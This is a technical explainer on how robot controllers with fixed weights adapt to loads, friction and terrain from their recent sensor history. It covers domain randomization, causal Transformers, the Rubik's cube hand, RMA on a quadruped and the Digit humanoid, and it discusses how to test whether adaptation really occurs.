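# In-context adaptation in causal Transformer controllers: adjusting to new terrain from history with fixed weights

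## What it means for a controller to adapt without changing its weights

In-context adaptation means that a controller's behaviour changes in response to its recent input history while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The term comes from research on language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without further training. Roboticists apply it to neural networks that compute a robot's next command from a short record of its sensor readings and past commands. Engineers train such a network in simulation, then copy it to the robot and do not train it further. If the robot steps onto a wet floor and walks differently because of the readings and commands from the last fraction of a second, it has adapted in context.

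This is useful for legged robots because they meet floors, loads and worn parts that nobody measured in advance, and a fall takes about a second, which leaves no time for retraining. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Transformers*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that the history of observations and actions holds useful information about the world, and that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use it to adjust its behaviour without updating its weights. This hypothesis is hard to test because a robot may stay on its feet on unfamiliar ground for quite different reasons, and telling them apart requires a fairly exact understanding of the control loop.

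### The control loop

The learned part of a walking controller is its policy, a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. At each time step the policy receives an observation consisting of joint angles and speeds, the rotation rate of the trunk, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, and a command such as "forward at half a metre per second". The sensor readings are called proprioception because they measure the robot's own joints and body motion. A controller with no other senses is called blind. The policy outputs an action, usually a target angle for each joint. Radosavovic and colleagues ran their policy 50 times a second, so each action covers 20 milliseconds.

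A target angle does not move a leg by itself. A second, much simpler loop, the PD controller (for "proportional-derivative"), turns the target into torque:

τ = Kp · (q* − q) − Kd · q̇

Here τ is the joint torque, q* the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The stiffness Kp pulls the joint toward the target like a spring, and the damping Kd resists fast motion. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a fuller version that adds a target speed and an extra torque planned in advance; setting both to zero gives the formula above. On the humanoid of Radosavovic and colleagues, the PD controller ran 1,000 times a second, or twenty times per policy decision.

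Like a spring, a PD controller can hold a load only when the joint is displaced from its target, so a loaded joint sags. Suppose a joint with a stiffness of 200 N·m/rad comes to rest 0.05 rad (about three degrees) short of its target. The controller is then supplying 200 × 0.05 = 10 N·m, which must equal the load torque because the joint is not moving. The PD controller will hold the joint there but never close the gap. A policy with evidence of the load could set the target 0.05 rad higher, and the joint would then settle at the angle needed for the gait. If that evidence came from the history, the correction would be a simple example of in-context adaptation.

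### What one observation leaves out

Loads, friction, slopes and the strength of a worn motor are hidden parameters, meaning properties of the robot or the ground that affect motion but that no sensor measures. A single reading does not reveal them, as the sagging joint shows. An angle of 0.40 rad at zero speed fits both an unloaded joint with a target of 0.40 rad and a joint carrying 10 N·m with a target of 0.45 rad. The controller needs both the target sent and the angle reached to tell these cases apart. In a moving leg, even this pair is ambiguous because part of the torque accelerates the leg, so several consecutive pairs are more informative than one.

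Friction is even harder to detect. Under the standard friction law, which *Physical AI* lists among the constraints on contact, the sideways force between foot and ground cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the force pressing them together. Below that limit, the foot stays put whether it is on rubber or wet tile. If a foot pushes sideways with 30 N under a load of 100 N and doesn't slip, this shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.3. How informative a history is therefore depends on what the robot did during it, not just on its length.

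*RoboAda* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that grasp and move objects. Camera images taken before the robot acts do not show that its response to commands has weakened. Once it acts, an estimate fitted to its motion reaches the true value within four to six chunks (short runs of actions). A heavier object makes a difference only after the gripper holds it. *Physical AI* points out that different physical conditions can produce indistinguishable histories, so sometimes the history never shows which condition is present.

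A history-conditioned policy reads past steps as well as the present one:

aₜ = π(oₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where o stands for an observation, a for an action and k for the number of earlier steps. The stretch that the policy can read is its context window. With k = 0 the formula describes a memoryless policy, which has only the current observation to go on.

### Training on many worlds at once

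Training has to teach a policy to use its history, because nothing in that formula makes it do so. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which starts with a network that acts roughly at random, scores its behaviour with a reward (for example, for matching the commanded speed and staying upright), and adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher scores. This takes tens of millions of interactions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) equates that with months of continuous operation on a real robot, which is why the training is done in a simulator.

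No simulator matches reality exactly, and engineers don't know in advance which floors the robot will meet. They therefore use domain randomization, which means training in many simulated worlds with randomly drawn hidden parameters. The training range is the range of values covered by these draws. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) varied 95 parameters for an arm that pushes a puck across a table, including the masses of the arm's links, the damping of its joints and the friction of the puck. Most of these were redrawn at the start of each attempt and then held constant.

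*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes drawing simulator parameters, such as the load, once per attempt as the most common practice, though one without a rigorous theoretical justification. This matters for adaptation because the load stays the same throughout the attempt, so evidence from the first second is still useful in the tenth. If the simulator redrew the load at every step, the past would carry no information about the present load.

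The training objective is an average over worlds:

J(π) = Σ p(ξ) · V(π, ξ), summed over all worlds ξ

Here ξ is a full set of hidden parameters, p(ξ) is the chance that the simulator draws it, and V(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a world with those parameters. If the parameters vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The objective has no term for inferring ξ, so it encourages inference only indirectly, as a small invented example shows.

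Suppose half the worlds have a floor with good grip and half have a slippery one, and the robot can't tell them apart from a single observation. Long strides earn a reward of 10 on the good floor and 0 on the slippery one, where the robot falls. Short strides earn 6 on both. A memoryless policy has to use the same stride in all worlds, so it chooses short strides, which average 6, over long ones, which average 5. A policy with history can start with a short stride, infer the grip from how the foot moves, and switch to long strides if the grip is good. Its average is close to (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, so maximizing J favours this policy. If short strides earned 9.9 instead of 6, however, inferring the floor would add only 0.05 to the average, and training could easily produce a policy that ignores its history. Domain randomization therefore rewards inference only to the extent that adapting the action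 to the world increases the reward.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a general version. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward over a set of M worlds, and they bound how far its total reward over H steps falls short of that of the best policy for the real world. The trained policy generally depends on history. Its shortfall is at most of the order of D√(M³ H log(MH)), which grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as H grows. Without memory, no such guarantee holds in the worst case. If every two worlds clearly differ at some state and action, the bound grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H. The proof compares the trained policy with a strategy that visits the informative states, rules out the worlds that do not fit, and then acts optimally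 for the one that remains. It shows that the trained policy cannot score much worse than this strategy, but not that it works the same way.

Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet with a walking robot. The first is that the expected number of steps from any state to any other is at most D, so the robot must be able to recover from any state. A biped that falls and cannot get up breaks this condition, and Chen and colleagues show that without it the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The second is that the real world is one of the training worlds or, when there are infinitely many of them, that training often draws worlds close to it.

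Lee (2026) notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that memory alone does not guarantee adaptation. The history has to contain informative measurements, and training has to teach the policy to use them. One way to do this is with a privileged teacher, a policy trained in simulation with access to the hidden parameters, which then supervises a student without that access. The teacher acts differently under 1 kg and under 3 kg because its inputs differ, and the student can match it in both cases only by recovering the difference from its history. Radosavovic and colleagues add a penalty to the reinforcement learning loss for the distance between the student's actions and the teacher's. The weight of the penalty falls to zero, typically by the middle of training, and from then on the student learns from reward alone. Lee also notes that the student cannot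 imitate the teacher exactly if the teacher relies on a fact that the history does not reveal. The student then has to learn a response that works tolerably well whatever that fact turns out to be.

### How a causal Transformer reads the history

A causal Transformer is a sequence model in which each time step can use information only from itself and earlier steps. Its input is a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers. In the controller of Radosavovic and colleagues, each token combines an observation with the action just before it. A small network turns the pair into a vector, and the model adds a code for its position in time. The context window holds 16 tokens, or 0.32 seconds at 50 steps a second.

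The tokens exchange information through attention. From every token the model computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying it with matrices that it learned in training. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, they combine as follows:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

The product Q Kᵀ contains a score for each pair of query and key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from becoming too large. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output for a token is the average of the values weighted by those shares. The causal mask sets each token's scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their shares are zero.

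The "weights" that stay fixed after training are the learned matrices. The model recomputes the attention shares, which are also called weights, and the values from incoming data at every step. In the sagging joint example, each token contains the target sent and the angle reached, so a value can carry the difference between them. If a query scores all 16 keys equally, each gets a share of 1/16 and the output is the average sag over the window. This average changes with the load even though the matrices don't, and a later layer can use it to set a higher target. The formula shows that a Transformer could adapt this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given trained controller does.

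A recurrent network, commonly an LSTM or a GRU, can also adapt with fixed weights. It carries its history in a fixed-size memory state, which it updates at every step. It can keep a running average of the sag just as well as a Transformer can.

### Four mechanisms that keep a loaded robot walking

Someone puts a heavy bag on a robot's back, the robot dips, and it walks on. Four different mechanisms could account for this.

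The PD controller alone may have kept the robot upright. When the joints sag, it increases the torque in proportion. This happens within milliseconds, by the same formula for every disturbance, and requires no change in the policy's output.

The policy may instead be robust, which means that it copes with many conditions using a single way of behaving. It takes short, flat, careful steps whether or not there is a bag. Its actions change as its observations change, but the same observation always leads to the same action. Bao and colleagues warn, as does Lee, that a policy that has to survive a very wide training range tends to be conservative, even on the ordinary robot. Peng and colleagues add that earlier memoryless policies for handling objects found robust strategies but had little means of adapting.

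An adaptive policy infers the condition from its history and behaves differently in each one. Given the same current observation after two histories, one recorded with the bag and one without, it takes different actions. The quadruped in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) works this way. Within half a second, one module identifies changed properties of the body, such as those caused by adding a 5 kg payload. The walking policy takes this estimate as an input and adjusts the gait. Many adaptive policies have no separate estimate that an engineer could read.

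Retraining, finally, changes the weights. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) takes a trained walking policy and trains it further for one specific physical condition, which may lie outside the original training range. The result can be very good, but retraining requires data and computation before it brings any benefit. In principle, clearing the context window distinguishes retraining from in-context adaptation, because it erases what the robot picked up in context but leaves the effect of retraining intact.

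Robust and adaptive policies are the hardest pair to tell apart, and comparing a policy with memory to one without is not enough to do it. In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) trained six versions of a policy that walks a quadruped along narrow beams, all with random payloads of 0 to 8 kg and a map of the terrain. In simulation, on a beam 8 cm wide and with 8 kg on the robot's left side, the version without memory crossed in 41.7% of trials. A version that also had a recurrent summary of its history crossed in 91.7%. The history must have supplied something besides the load, because a version that had no such summary but received the true mass and inertia directly from the simulator crossed in only 78.6%. The speed of the trunk is a plausible candidate, since the observation does not include it.

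### Estimating a load in 16 steps

Suppose the invented joint's load hangs 0.25 m from the joint on a massless link. The 10 N·m of torque then correspond to a load of 10 / (9.81 × 0.25), or about 4.1 kg. A real reading would be noisier, so suppose each step gives an estimate of the load with an independent error of 1 kg (one standard deviation). Averaging n of these estimates divides the error by √n. Sixteen steps, which take about a third of a second, reduce it to 1/√16 = 0.25 kg.

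Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because readings 20 milliseconds apart come from the same swing of the same leg and share the same sensor bias. If the errors of any two steps have a correlation of 0.2, the error after sixteen steps is 0.5 kg, and a longer window cannot reduce it below about 0.45 kg.

Suppose the simulator drew training loads evenly between −1 and 3 kg, where a negative load means a robot lighter than its nominal model. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible load before any reading, and multiplies each probability by how well that load explains the readings. The training distribution can serve as the prior; Muratore and colleagues likewise interpret the distribution over simulators as a representation of uncertainty. For a true load of 1 kg, the learner's estimate ends up within about 0.25 kg of the true value, as the average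 did.

Suppose the true load is 15 kg. The prior gives zero probability to every load above 3 kg, and no reading can change that. Of the remaining loads, 3 kg fits the readings best, so the learner's estimate approaches 3 kg. The estimate is about 2.92 kg after one reading of 15 kg and 2.995 kg after sixteen such readings, with an uncertainty of about 0.005 kg. It is then wrong by about 12 kg, but its uncertainty is one fiftieth of what it was for the 1 kg load. A longer history reduces the uncertainty further but cannot move the estimate above 3 kg.

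A trained network is not an ideal Bayesian learner. The joint sags by 0.037 rad at 3 kg and by 0.184 rad at 15 kg, and training does not determine what the network will output for the larger sag. It may correctly raise the target in proportion to the sag, or it may level off or produce something useless. The calculation shows that the training objective gives no reason to expect the correct output, but it does not predict what a network will do.

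Demonstrations with heavy loads are also difficult to interpret, because a robot might walk under 15 kg without anything in its controller having registered 15 kg. Suppose the robot carries that load, but the policy responds as if to 3 kg and raises the target by 0.037 rad. The PD controller supplies the rest of the torque, and the joint comes to rest 0.147 rad, or about eight degrees, too low. The robot may still walk if its gait tolerates that error.

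### Three kinds of novelty

When engineers say that a controller handled a condition it had never met, they may mean three rather different things.

The condition may be a new value inside the training range, such as a load of 1.7 kg after training on 1.6 and 1.8 kg. This is nearly trivial for one parameter, but not for the 95 parameters of Peng and colleagues. Splitting each parameter's range into just two halves gives 2⁹⁵ combinations, about 4 × 10²⁸. Training covers only a tiny fraction of these, so almost any real robot is a new combination, even when each of its parameters lies within range. Domain randomization has the most to offer in this case. Lee expects it to help when the real system falls within, or near, the variations in training.

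The value may also lie outside the training range, like the 15 kg load. Ren and colleagues trained their quadruped with loads of up to 8 kg and tested it with up to 12 kg. Its mass estimates were worse for loads of 9 to 12 kg than for loads within the training range. The policy that combined an explicit load estimate with a summary of its history crossed the 8 cm beam in 95.3% of trials at 8 kg and in 69.8% at 10 kg. Some of that drop would happen to any controller, since a heavier load is harder to balance. But a policy that received the true mass and inertia also got worse between 10 and 12 kg. So a good estimate is not enough, because the policy also needs a suitable response to a load it never carried in training, and either can fail on its own.

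The last possibility is that the controller meets a kind of condition that training never varied. Bao and colleagues give the example of deformable ground. Simulating it takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train on rigid, flat surfaces, and the resulting policies fail on carpet and grass. The simulator had no parameter for softness, so this differs from a parameter taking a value outside its training range. An ideal Bayesian learner would have no hypothesis for soft ground and would settle on whichever training condition came closest.

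A controller can infer the wrong condition and still act correctly. Suppose training varied the load on the hypothetical joint but not the motor's strength, and the real motor delivers only 70% of the torque it should. Under a 2 kg load, the joint then sags by 0.035 rad, as it would under 2.9 kg with a full-strength motor. The controller overestimates the load, but raising the target by 0.035 rad still corrects the posture. The wrong estimate becomes a problem when a heavy load and a weak motor require different actions, as they might on landing from a high step.

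It is also not always clear whether a condition is a new kind or just a new value of something varied in training. A controller may never have trained with a cable pulling it steadily backward, but the pull has much in common mechanically with walking uphill, so a controller trained on slopes may cope with it. The conclusions we can draw about adaptation from a test on unfamiliar ground therefore depend on what the training varied and over what range.

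## A robot hand and a quadruped that adapted from history before Transformers

Robots were adapting from their own history before anyone controlled them with Transformers, and two projects did much to shape the later work. In one, at OpenAI, a recurrent network controlled a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. The hand's designers devised tests for adaptation that also apply to other controllers. The other project was a small quadruped with a separate module that estimated the conditions it was walking in.

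The robot hand and the quadruped both followed a 2017 experiment on the value of memory. Peng and colleagues trained several networks to push a puck under randomized dynamics, then compared them in simulation and on a real arm. In simulation, an LSTM succeeded in 91% of attempts and a memoryless network in 83%. The gap was wider on the real arm, which the team had barely calibrated. There, the LSTM succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts and the memoryless network in 67% of 12. Another network had no recurrent memory but received the last eight states and actions as extra inputs. It succeeded in 87% of attempts in simulation and 70% on the real arm, so this short history was not enough to match the LSTM.

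These figures do not show whether the LSTM used its memory to infer anything about the puck or only to average out noise in the sensor readings. When Peng and colleagues trained the LSTM without noise, its success rate on the real arm dropped to 25%. It dropped to 48% when they instead fixed the puck's friction during training.

### A training range that widens by itself

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used a five-fingered hand with 20 controllable joints. An ordinary solver program chose the sequence of moves, and a neural network controlled the hand to carry them out. Each move was either a flip, which brings another face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face. The network, an LSTM with 1,024 units, picked an action every 0.08 seconds. Its inputs were the fingertip positions, the cube's position, orientation and face angles,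 and the current goal.

The team had already found memory useful for an easier task, turning a plain block in the hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the real hand completed a median of 13 turns per trial with an LSTM policy and 3.5 with a memoryless one. But when Akkaya and colleagues ran the same LSTM policy again a year later, the median was 2, presumably because the policy, even with memory, failed to adjust to fairly ordinary changes in the hand and its surroundings.

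Their remedy was automatic domain randomization, which widens the training range as the policy improves. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and the simulator draws values uniformly between them. At the start both limits equal a calibrated value, so the policy trains in a single simulated environment. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to one of its limits, draws the others as usual, and counts how many moves the policy completes. After 240 attempts at a limit, it averages the counts. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the limit outward by a small step, and if the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit back inward.

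Akkaya and colleagues measure the width of the resulting range as an entropy:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upper limitᵢ − lower limitᵢ), summed over all d parameters

The team's best cube policy reached an entropy of 0.479, while the ranges they had earlier set by hand had an entropy of at most −0.569. The difference is 1.048, so a typical range was at least about 2.9 times as wide (e^1.048 ≈ 2.9) in the units the algorithm uses.

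They hypothesise that training on a wide enough range of worlds leads to emergent meta-learning, or learning to learn. Here that means the network's memory updates work as a procedure for learning the dynamics of the current world, which is in-context adaptation through a recurrent memory. It is emergent because the reward does not explicitly require it. They argue that a network of finite size cannot store a separate solution for each of a vast number of worlds, so it has to learn a general procedure for adjusting to whichever one it is in.

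This argument overlooks that a network can also use one cautious solution for all worlds, which takes little capacity and no memory. Whether training produces such a solution depends on how much reward is lost by being cautious, as in the example of long and short strides. A network that stored separate solutions would also still have to identify which world it was in. The distinction between storing solutions and learning to learn matters mainly outside the training range, where the network has no stored solution but a general procedure may still work.

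The wider range helped on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies on the block task for 13.8 days each, one with hand-set ranges and one with automatic randomization. In simulation they performed about equally, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 turns out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 turns and the one trained with automatic randomization averaged 13.3. A policy trained for much longer averaged 32. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed at least half of a full scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two.

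Irpan (2019), in a blog post, objects that these cube figures relied on sensors inside the cube that measured its face angles. With cameras alone, the counts were two out of ten and zero. Irpan also points to the work done on the simulator. On a simplified cube, a better model of the hand's tendons, together with calibration, raised the average from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. Randomizing friction or mass does not help with a force that the simulator leaves out. Success on the real hand therefore reflects some mixture of a more accurate simulator, a more robust policy and adaptation, and we cannot tell from the success rate how much each contributed.

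### Wiping the memory and breaking a joint

To test for adaptation directly, Akkaya and colleagues returned to simulation, where they could average over 10,000 trials. The hand performed only flips, up to 50 per trial. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips sped up to about 4 seconds.

The average time per flip can fall even if the policy never adapts. If the hand tends to drop the cube early in difficult worlds, the later flips come mostly from easy ones. Akkaya and colleagues therefore computed the times only from trials that reached all 50 flips, so that every average covers the same worlds. The first flip may still be slow just because each trial starts with the cube in a random position, where the hand may have a poor grip.

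To get around this, the team reset the LSTM's memory state after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth, and changed nothing else. The flip after each reset took noticeably longer, and the times then came down again. Since the cube, the hand, the dynamics and the weights were the same immediately before and after the reset, the loss of history must have caused the slowdown. But the slowdown was much smaller than the delay on the first flip, and the risk of dropping the cube stayed close to zero, so a good part of the improvement at the start of a trial came from getting the cube into a better position.

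A reset also erases the policy's knowledge of the cube's speed, along with its knowledge of the dynamics. The policy can only get the speed from memory, because its inputs include the cube's position but not its speed. A few steps should be enough to restore it, so a slowdown lasting several seconds needs a different explanation. There is a similar ambiguity in a test from *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), which describes recurrent controllers for simulated robots with many body shapes. When the memory was held at zero for the first 100 steps, the robots moved poorly, and they recovered their usual reward once the memory was working. This shows that the controllers needed their memory, but not whether they needed it for the robot's shape or for something more short-lived.

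In another version of the hand test, the simulator resampled all the dynamics mid-trial and left the policy's memory intact. Flip times again rose and then fell. For a policy that does not adapt, the new dynamics should be no harder on average than the old ones, because both come from the same distribution. A sudden change might jolt the cube, but that should affect only one flip. The hand was also more likely to fail after this change than after a memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still acting as the old dynamics required, so outdated information was worse than no information.

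They also disabled a randomly chosen joint. Training had varied the joints' ranges and damping and the motors' force, but the list of randomizations does not include an immobile joint, so this was nearly a new kind of condition. When the joint was broken from the start, flip times and failure rates improved throughout the 50 flips but never reached those of an intact hand. When the joint broke partway through, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never quite matched that of the hand broken from the start. The memory may have adapted to an intact hand and been slow to change, or the policy may simply have had less time with the broken joint.

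The falling failure rate is weaker evidence of adaptation than the falling times, because the times can be averaged over completed trials alone and the failure rate cannot. Suppose the hand loses an important joint in half the trials and then fails at 20% of flips, while in the other half it loses an unimportant joint and fails at 2%. The overall failure rate is 11% on the first flip. By the eleventh, 11% of the first group are still going, compared with 82% of the second, so the overall rate falls to about 4% without any adaptation.

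All of these measurements come from simulation. The team also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe, and the policy still completed several moves under each condition. They did not measure performance over time in these tests, so the result could reflect either robustness or adaptation. They noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a face rotation for a while. They speculate that after several seconds with the cube nearly motionless, the policy's memory no longer held the information needed for a flip.

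### Reading hidden parameters out of the memory

If the policy infers hidden parameters, its memory state should contain some information about them. To check this, Akkaya and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict a hidden parameter from the memory state alone. For example, the probe predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. They then tested it on worlds that were not in its training data.

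At the start of a trial, the probe did little better than chance. After a few seconds of manipulation, it predicted the cube's size correctly more than 80% of the time, but the Rubik's cube's mass only 50 to 60% of the time. The block-turning policy's memory contained more information about mass. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because that policy tosses the block, which makes mass important, while the Rubik's cube policy turns the cube over more carefully.

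A finer probe sorted cube sizes, which ranged from 49 to 66 mm, into eight equal bins. Random guessing would leave 3 bits of uncertainty. The probe's uncertainty levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four bins, so it could narrow the size to roughly half the range. This is coarse, but it may be all the task requires.

Probe accuracy also rose with the width of the training range, from 68% for the narrowest block policy to 83% for the widest, which fits the meta-learning hypothesis. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, which may explain some or all of the increase.

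A probe can show that information is present, but not that the policy uses it. Some of the information about size may come from the current observation rather than from memory, since fingertips gripping a large cube are farther apart. A second probe, given only the current observation, would show how much the history adds.

### Rapid motor adaptation on a quadruped

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) made the inference a separate part of the controller. Their robot was the Unitree A1, a quadruped that weighs about 12 kg. Training has two phases.

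In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the conditions: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the terrain under the feet. An encoder compresses them into a vector z of eight numbers. The base policy takes z, the current state and the previous action, and outputs target joint angles. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so z comes to represent the aspects of the conditions that should change the robot's behaviour.

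A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers. In the second phase, an adaptation module therefore learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, aₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), trained to minimize ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖²

Here x is the robot's state and φ is the module. The simulator provides the true z, so this is ordinary supervised learning. During this phase the robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. The module therefore learns from stumbling and smooth walking, both of which will occur on a real robot.

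On the A1, the base policy runs 100 times a second and the module ten times. The two run independently, and the base policy always uses the module's latest estimate. Loads and friction change slowly compared with the motion of a leg, so an estimate that is a tenth of a second old is usually good enough.

Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation, with 1,000 trials for each of three training runs. The test ranges were somewhat wider than the training ranges; for example, payloads went up to 7 kg instead of 6. The conditions changed about once a second.

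| Controller | What it has to go on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True z from the simulator | 76.2% |
| RMA | z estimated from history | 73.5% |
| Robust policy | Trained without z | 62.4% |
| Parameter estimation | The 17 numbers, estimated from history | 56.5% |
| RMA without its module | No estimate of z | 52.1% |

Switching off the module lowers RMA's performance by 21 percentage points, but this overstates the benefit of adaptation because the base policy had learned to rely on z and then had to do without it. The robust policy is a fairer comparison because it learned to walk without z from the beginning, and RMA beats it by 11 points. RMA comes within three points of the expert, which shows that half a second of history contained most of what the base policy needed.

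On the real robot, RMA carried up to 12 kg, twice the largest payload in training, with a high success rate. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward. Each figure comes from at most five trials, and the team did not run the robust policy on the real robot, to avoid damaging the hardware. It is unclear how much of the 12 kg the module detected, since a robot can walk under a load that its controller underestimates.

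In the oil test, Kumar and colleagues wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and had it walk across an oily plastic sheet, which it managed in 90% of runs. In the run they plot, two components of the module's estimate, ẑ, shifted when the feet began to slip. The gait then returned roughly to its normal rhythm, while the knee torque settled slightly higher and ẑ kept its new value for as long as the surface was slippery. Throwing a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back produced a similar pattern. The estimate evidently responded to the change in conditions, but testing whether this response caused the recovery would require holding ẑ at its earlier value and seeing whether the robot fell.

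### A separate estimate or a single network

The hand's single network had to learn what to remember, while RMA has a separate module for estimation. Peng and colleagues had argued for a single network in 2017, on the grounds that an explicit estimator requires engineers to decide in advance which parameters matter. RMA partly avoids this objection because it estimates z instead of the parameters themselves, which is why Bao and colleagues class it as an implicit method.

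The difficulty of telling extra weight from weak motors is a good reason to avoid estimating the parameters. This ambiguity appeared in the sagging joint, and Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) point out in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* that it also arises in quadcopters. It may help explain why the controller that estimated all 17 numbers did worse than the robust policy. It also means that low probe accuracy for mass, as in the hand, does not rule out adaptation, because the memory might hold a combination of mass and motor strength.

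Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that read the history directly. They report unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation, but give no figures. The network could not run more than ten times a second on the robot's computer, a limitation of the hardware rather than the approach. Zhang and colleagues describe a weakness in RMA's two phases. The encoder may put information into z that cannot be inferred from any history, so the module cannot reproduce it. They instead train all the parts together and penalize the encoder for producing a z that cannot be predicted from the history.

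More recent evidence suggests that separately estimating the robot's state and terrain can help during training but may not be needed afterwards. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single LSTM policy for blind walking. During training, a side branch reconstructed the robot's true state and the terrain from the LSTM's output, which pushed the network to retain that information. The deployed controller does not use this branch. In simulation, the controller reached terrain levels 15% higher than one that feeds explicit estimates to its policy, with 44% less computation per step.

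Both designs remain in use. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* gives its policy an explicit description of the body, and 2026 work that compares history with retraining uses RMA as a baseline. *DexFormer* (2026) notes that others have applied RMA to bipeds, arms and hands, but it controls hands of many shapes with one Transformer and no separate module.

### Which of the hand's tests work for any controller

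The memory reset is a good test of adaptation in any controller because it changes only the history, so the body, ground, PD controller and weights cannot explain a change in behaviour. In a Transformer, the equivalent is to clear the context window. But an empty window in the middle of a walk could disturb the network simply because it may be unlike anything in training. A stricter test would replace the history with one recorded under another condition, such as a heavier load, while matching the current observation. If the actions then shift toward those that suit the heavier load, the controller is using its history to estimate the load.

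Changing the conditions partway through a trial is nearly as informative, provided that performance recovers while the new condition persists and the averages cover the same set of trials throughout. Judging how complete the recovery is also requires a comparison run with the new condition present from the start, as with the hand whose joint was broken all along. The expected speed of recovery depends on the type of memory. A recurrent network can retain outdated information indefinitely, whereas a Transformer with a short context window loses that information as soon as it falls outside the window.

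Improvement over successive moves is weaker evidence of adaptation, since a better grip or the loss of difficult trials can also produce it. A successful probe is not enough either, because a policy may carry information about a load without using it to choose actions. Probing is most useful after a reset or a change of conditions has shown that the controller's history matters, because it can then help identify what the controller has inferred.

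## The Digit humanoid, which walks on a third of a second of history

Digit is a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics that stands 1.6 m tall and weighs 45 kg. Radosavovic and colleagues used it to test their hypothesis that a Transformer can adjust to the ground from its own recent history. They posted the study as a preprint in 2023, and *Science Robotics* published a revised version in 2024. The group later trained one controller for Digit by having it predict recordings of walking, and another for hiking trails. All of these controllers are causal Transformers, normally with a context window of 16 steps, or 0.32 seconds.

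Digit walked on nearly every surface the group tried. It is less clear how much the controller's use of history helped, because most of the results could also be explained with little or no memory.

### The network and its training

The network has four Transformer blocks and 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny by language-model standards. Each token combines the previous action with 66 other numbers: the angles and speeds of 26 joints, the velocity and rotation rate of the trunk, the direction of gravity, the commanded speeds and a clock signal for timing the steps. The action sets target angles for 16 joints and, for eight leg joints, also sets the stiffness and damping of the PD controller.

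Training begins with a privileged teacher, a network without memory that receives 147 parameters of the robot and its environment and a map of 121 terrain heights. The Transformer then learns from a reinforcement learning loss plus the teacher term described earlier, which fades to zero by about the middle of training. According to UC Berkeley's project page, the simulator produced about 10 billion samples in roughly a day, equivalent to more than six years of walking at 50 samples a second.

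The simulator multiplied the robot's masses by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the friction by 0.3 to 2 and the motor strength by 0.85 to 1.15. The ground was a smooth plane, a rough plane or a smooth slope with a grade of up to 10% (5.7 degrees). It never had steps or other discrete obstacles.

### Tests outdoors and in the laboratory

The group walked Digit for a week over plazas, sidewalks, running tracks and grass fields, some dry and some wet, and saw no falls. These surfaces were new to the controller, but it is blind, so a surface affects it only through the forces on the robot's feet. If wet concrete has 60% of the default friction, that value is well within the training range. A robust policy with one cautious gait might also have walked all week without falling.

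In the laboratory, the first version of the controller coped with carpet, scattered cables and slippery plastic. The plastic was the hardest, according to an earlier UC Berkeley project page. Digit also carried loads of different shapes and masses. In one test, someone tied a cable to the robot's back and pulled while it tried to walk forward. Digit resisted for a while and fell when the pull became very hard. Without a memoryless version for comparison, we cannot tell whether history affected how long it resisted.

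Radosavovic and colleagues compared their Transformer controller with the one Agility Robotics supplied at the time, which plans movements with an explicit model of the robot. They tested both in Agility's simulator, with 10 runs on each terrain. Both handled slopes well. The Transformer did better on planks that shifted underfoot and on steps, where Agility's controller struggled to recover after a foot caught.

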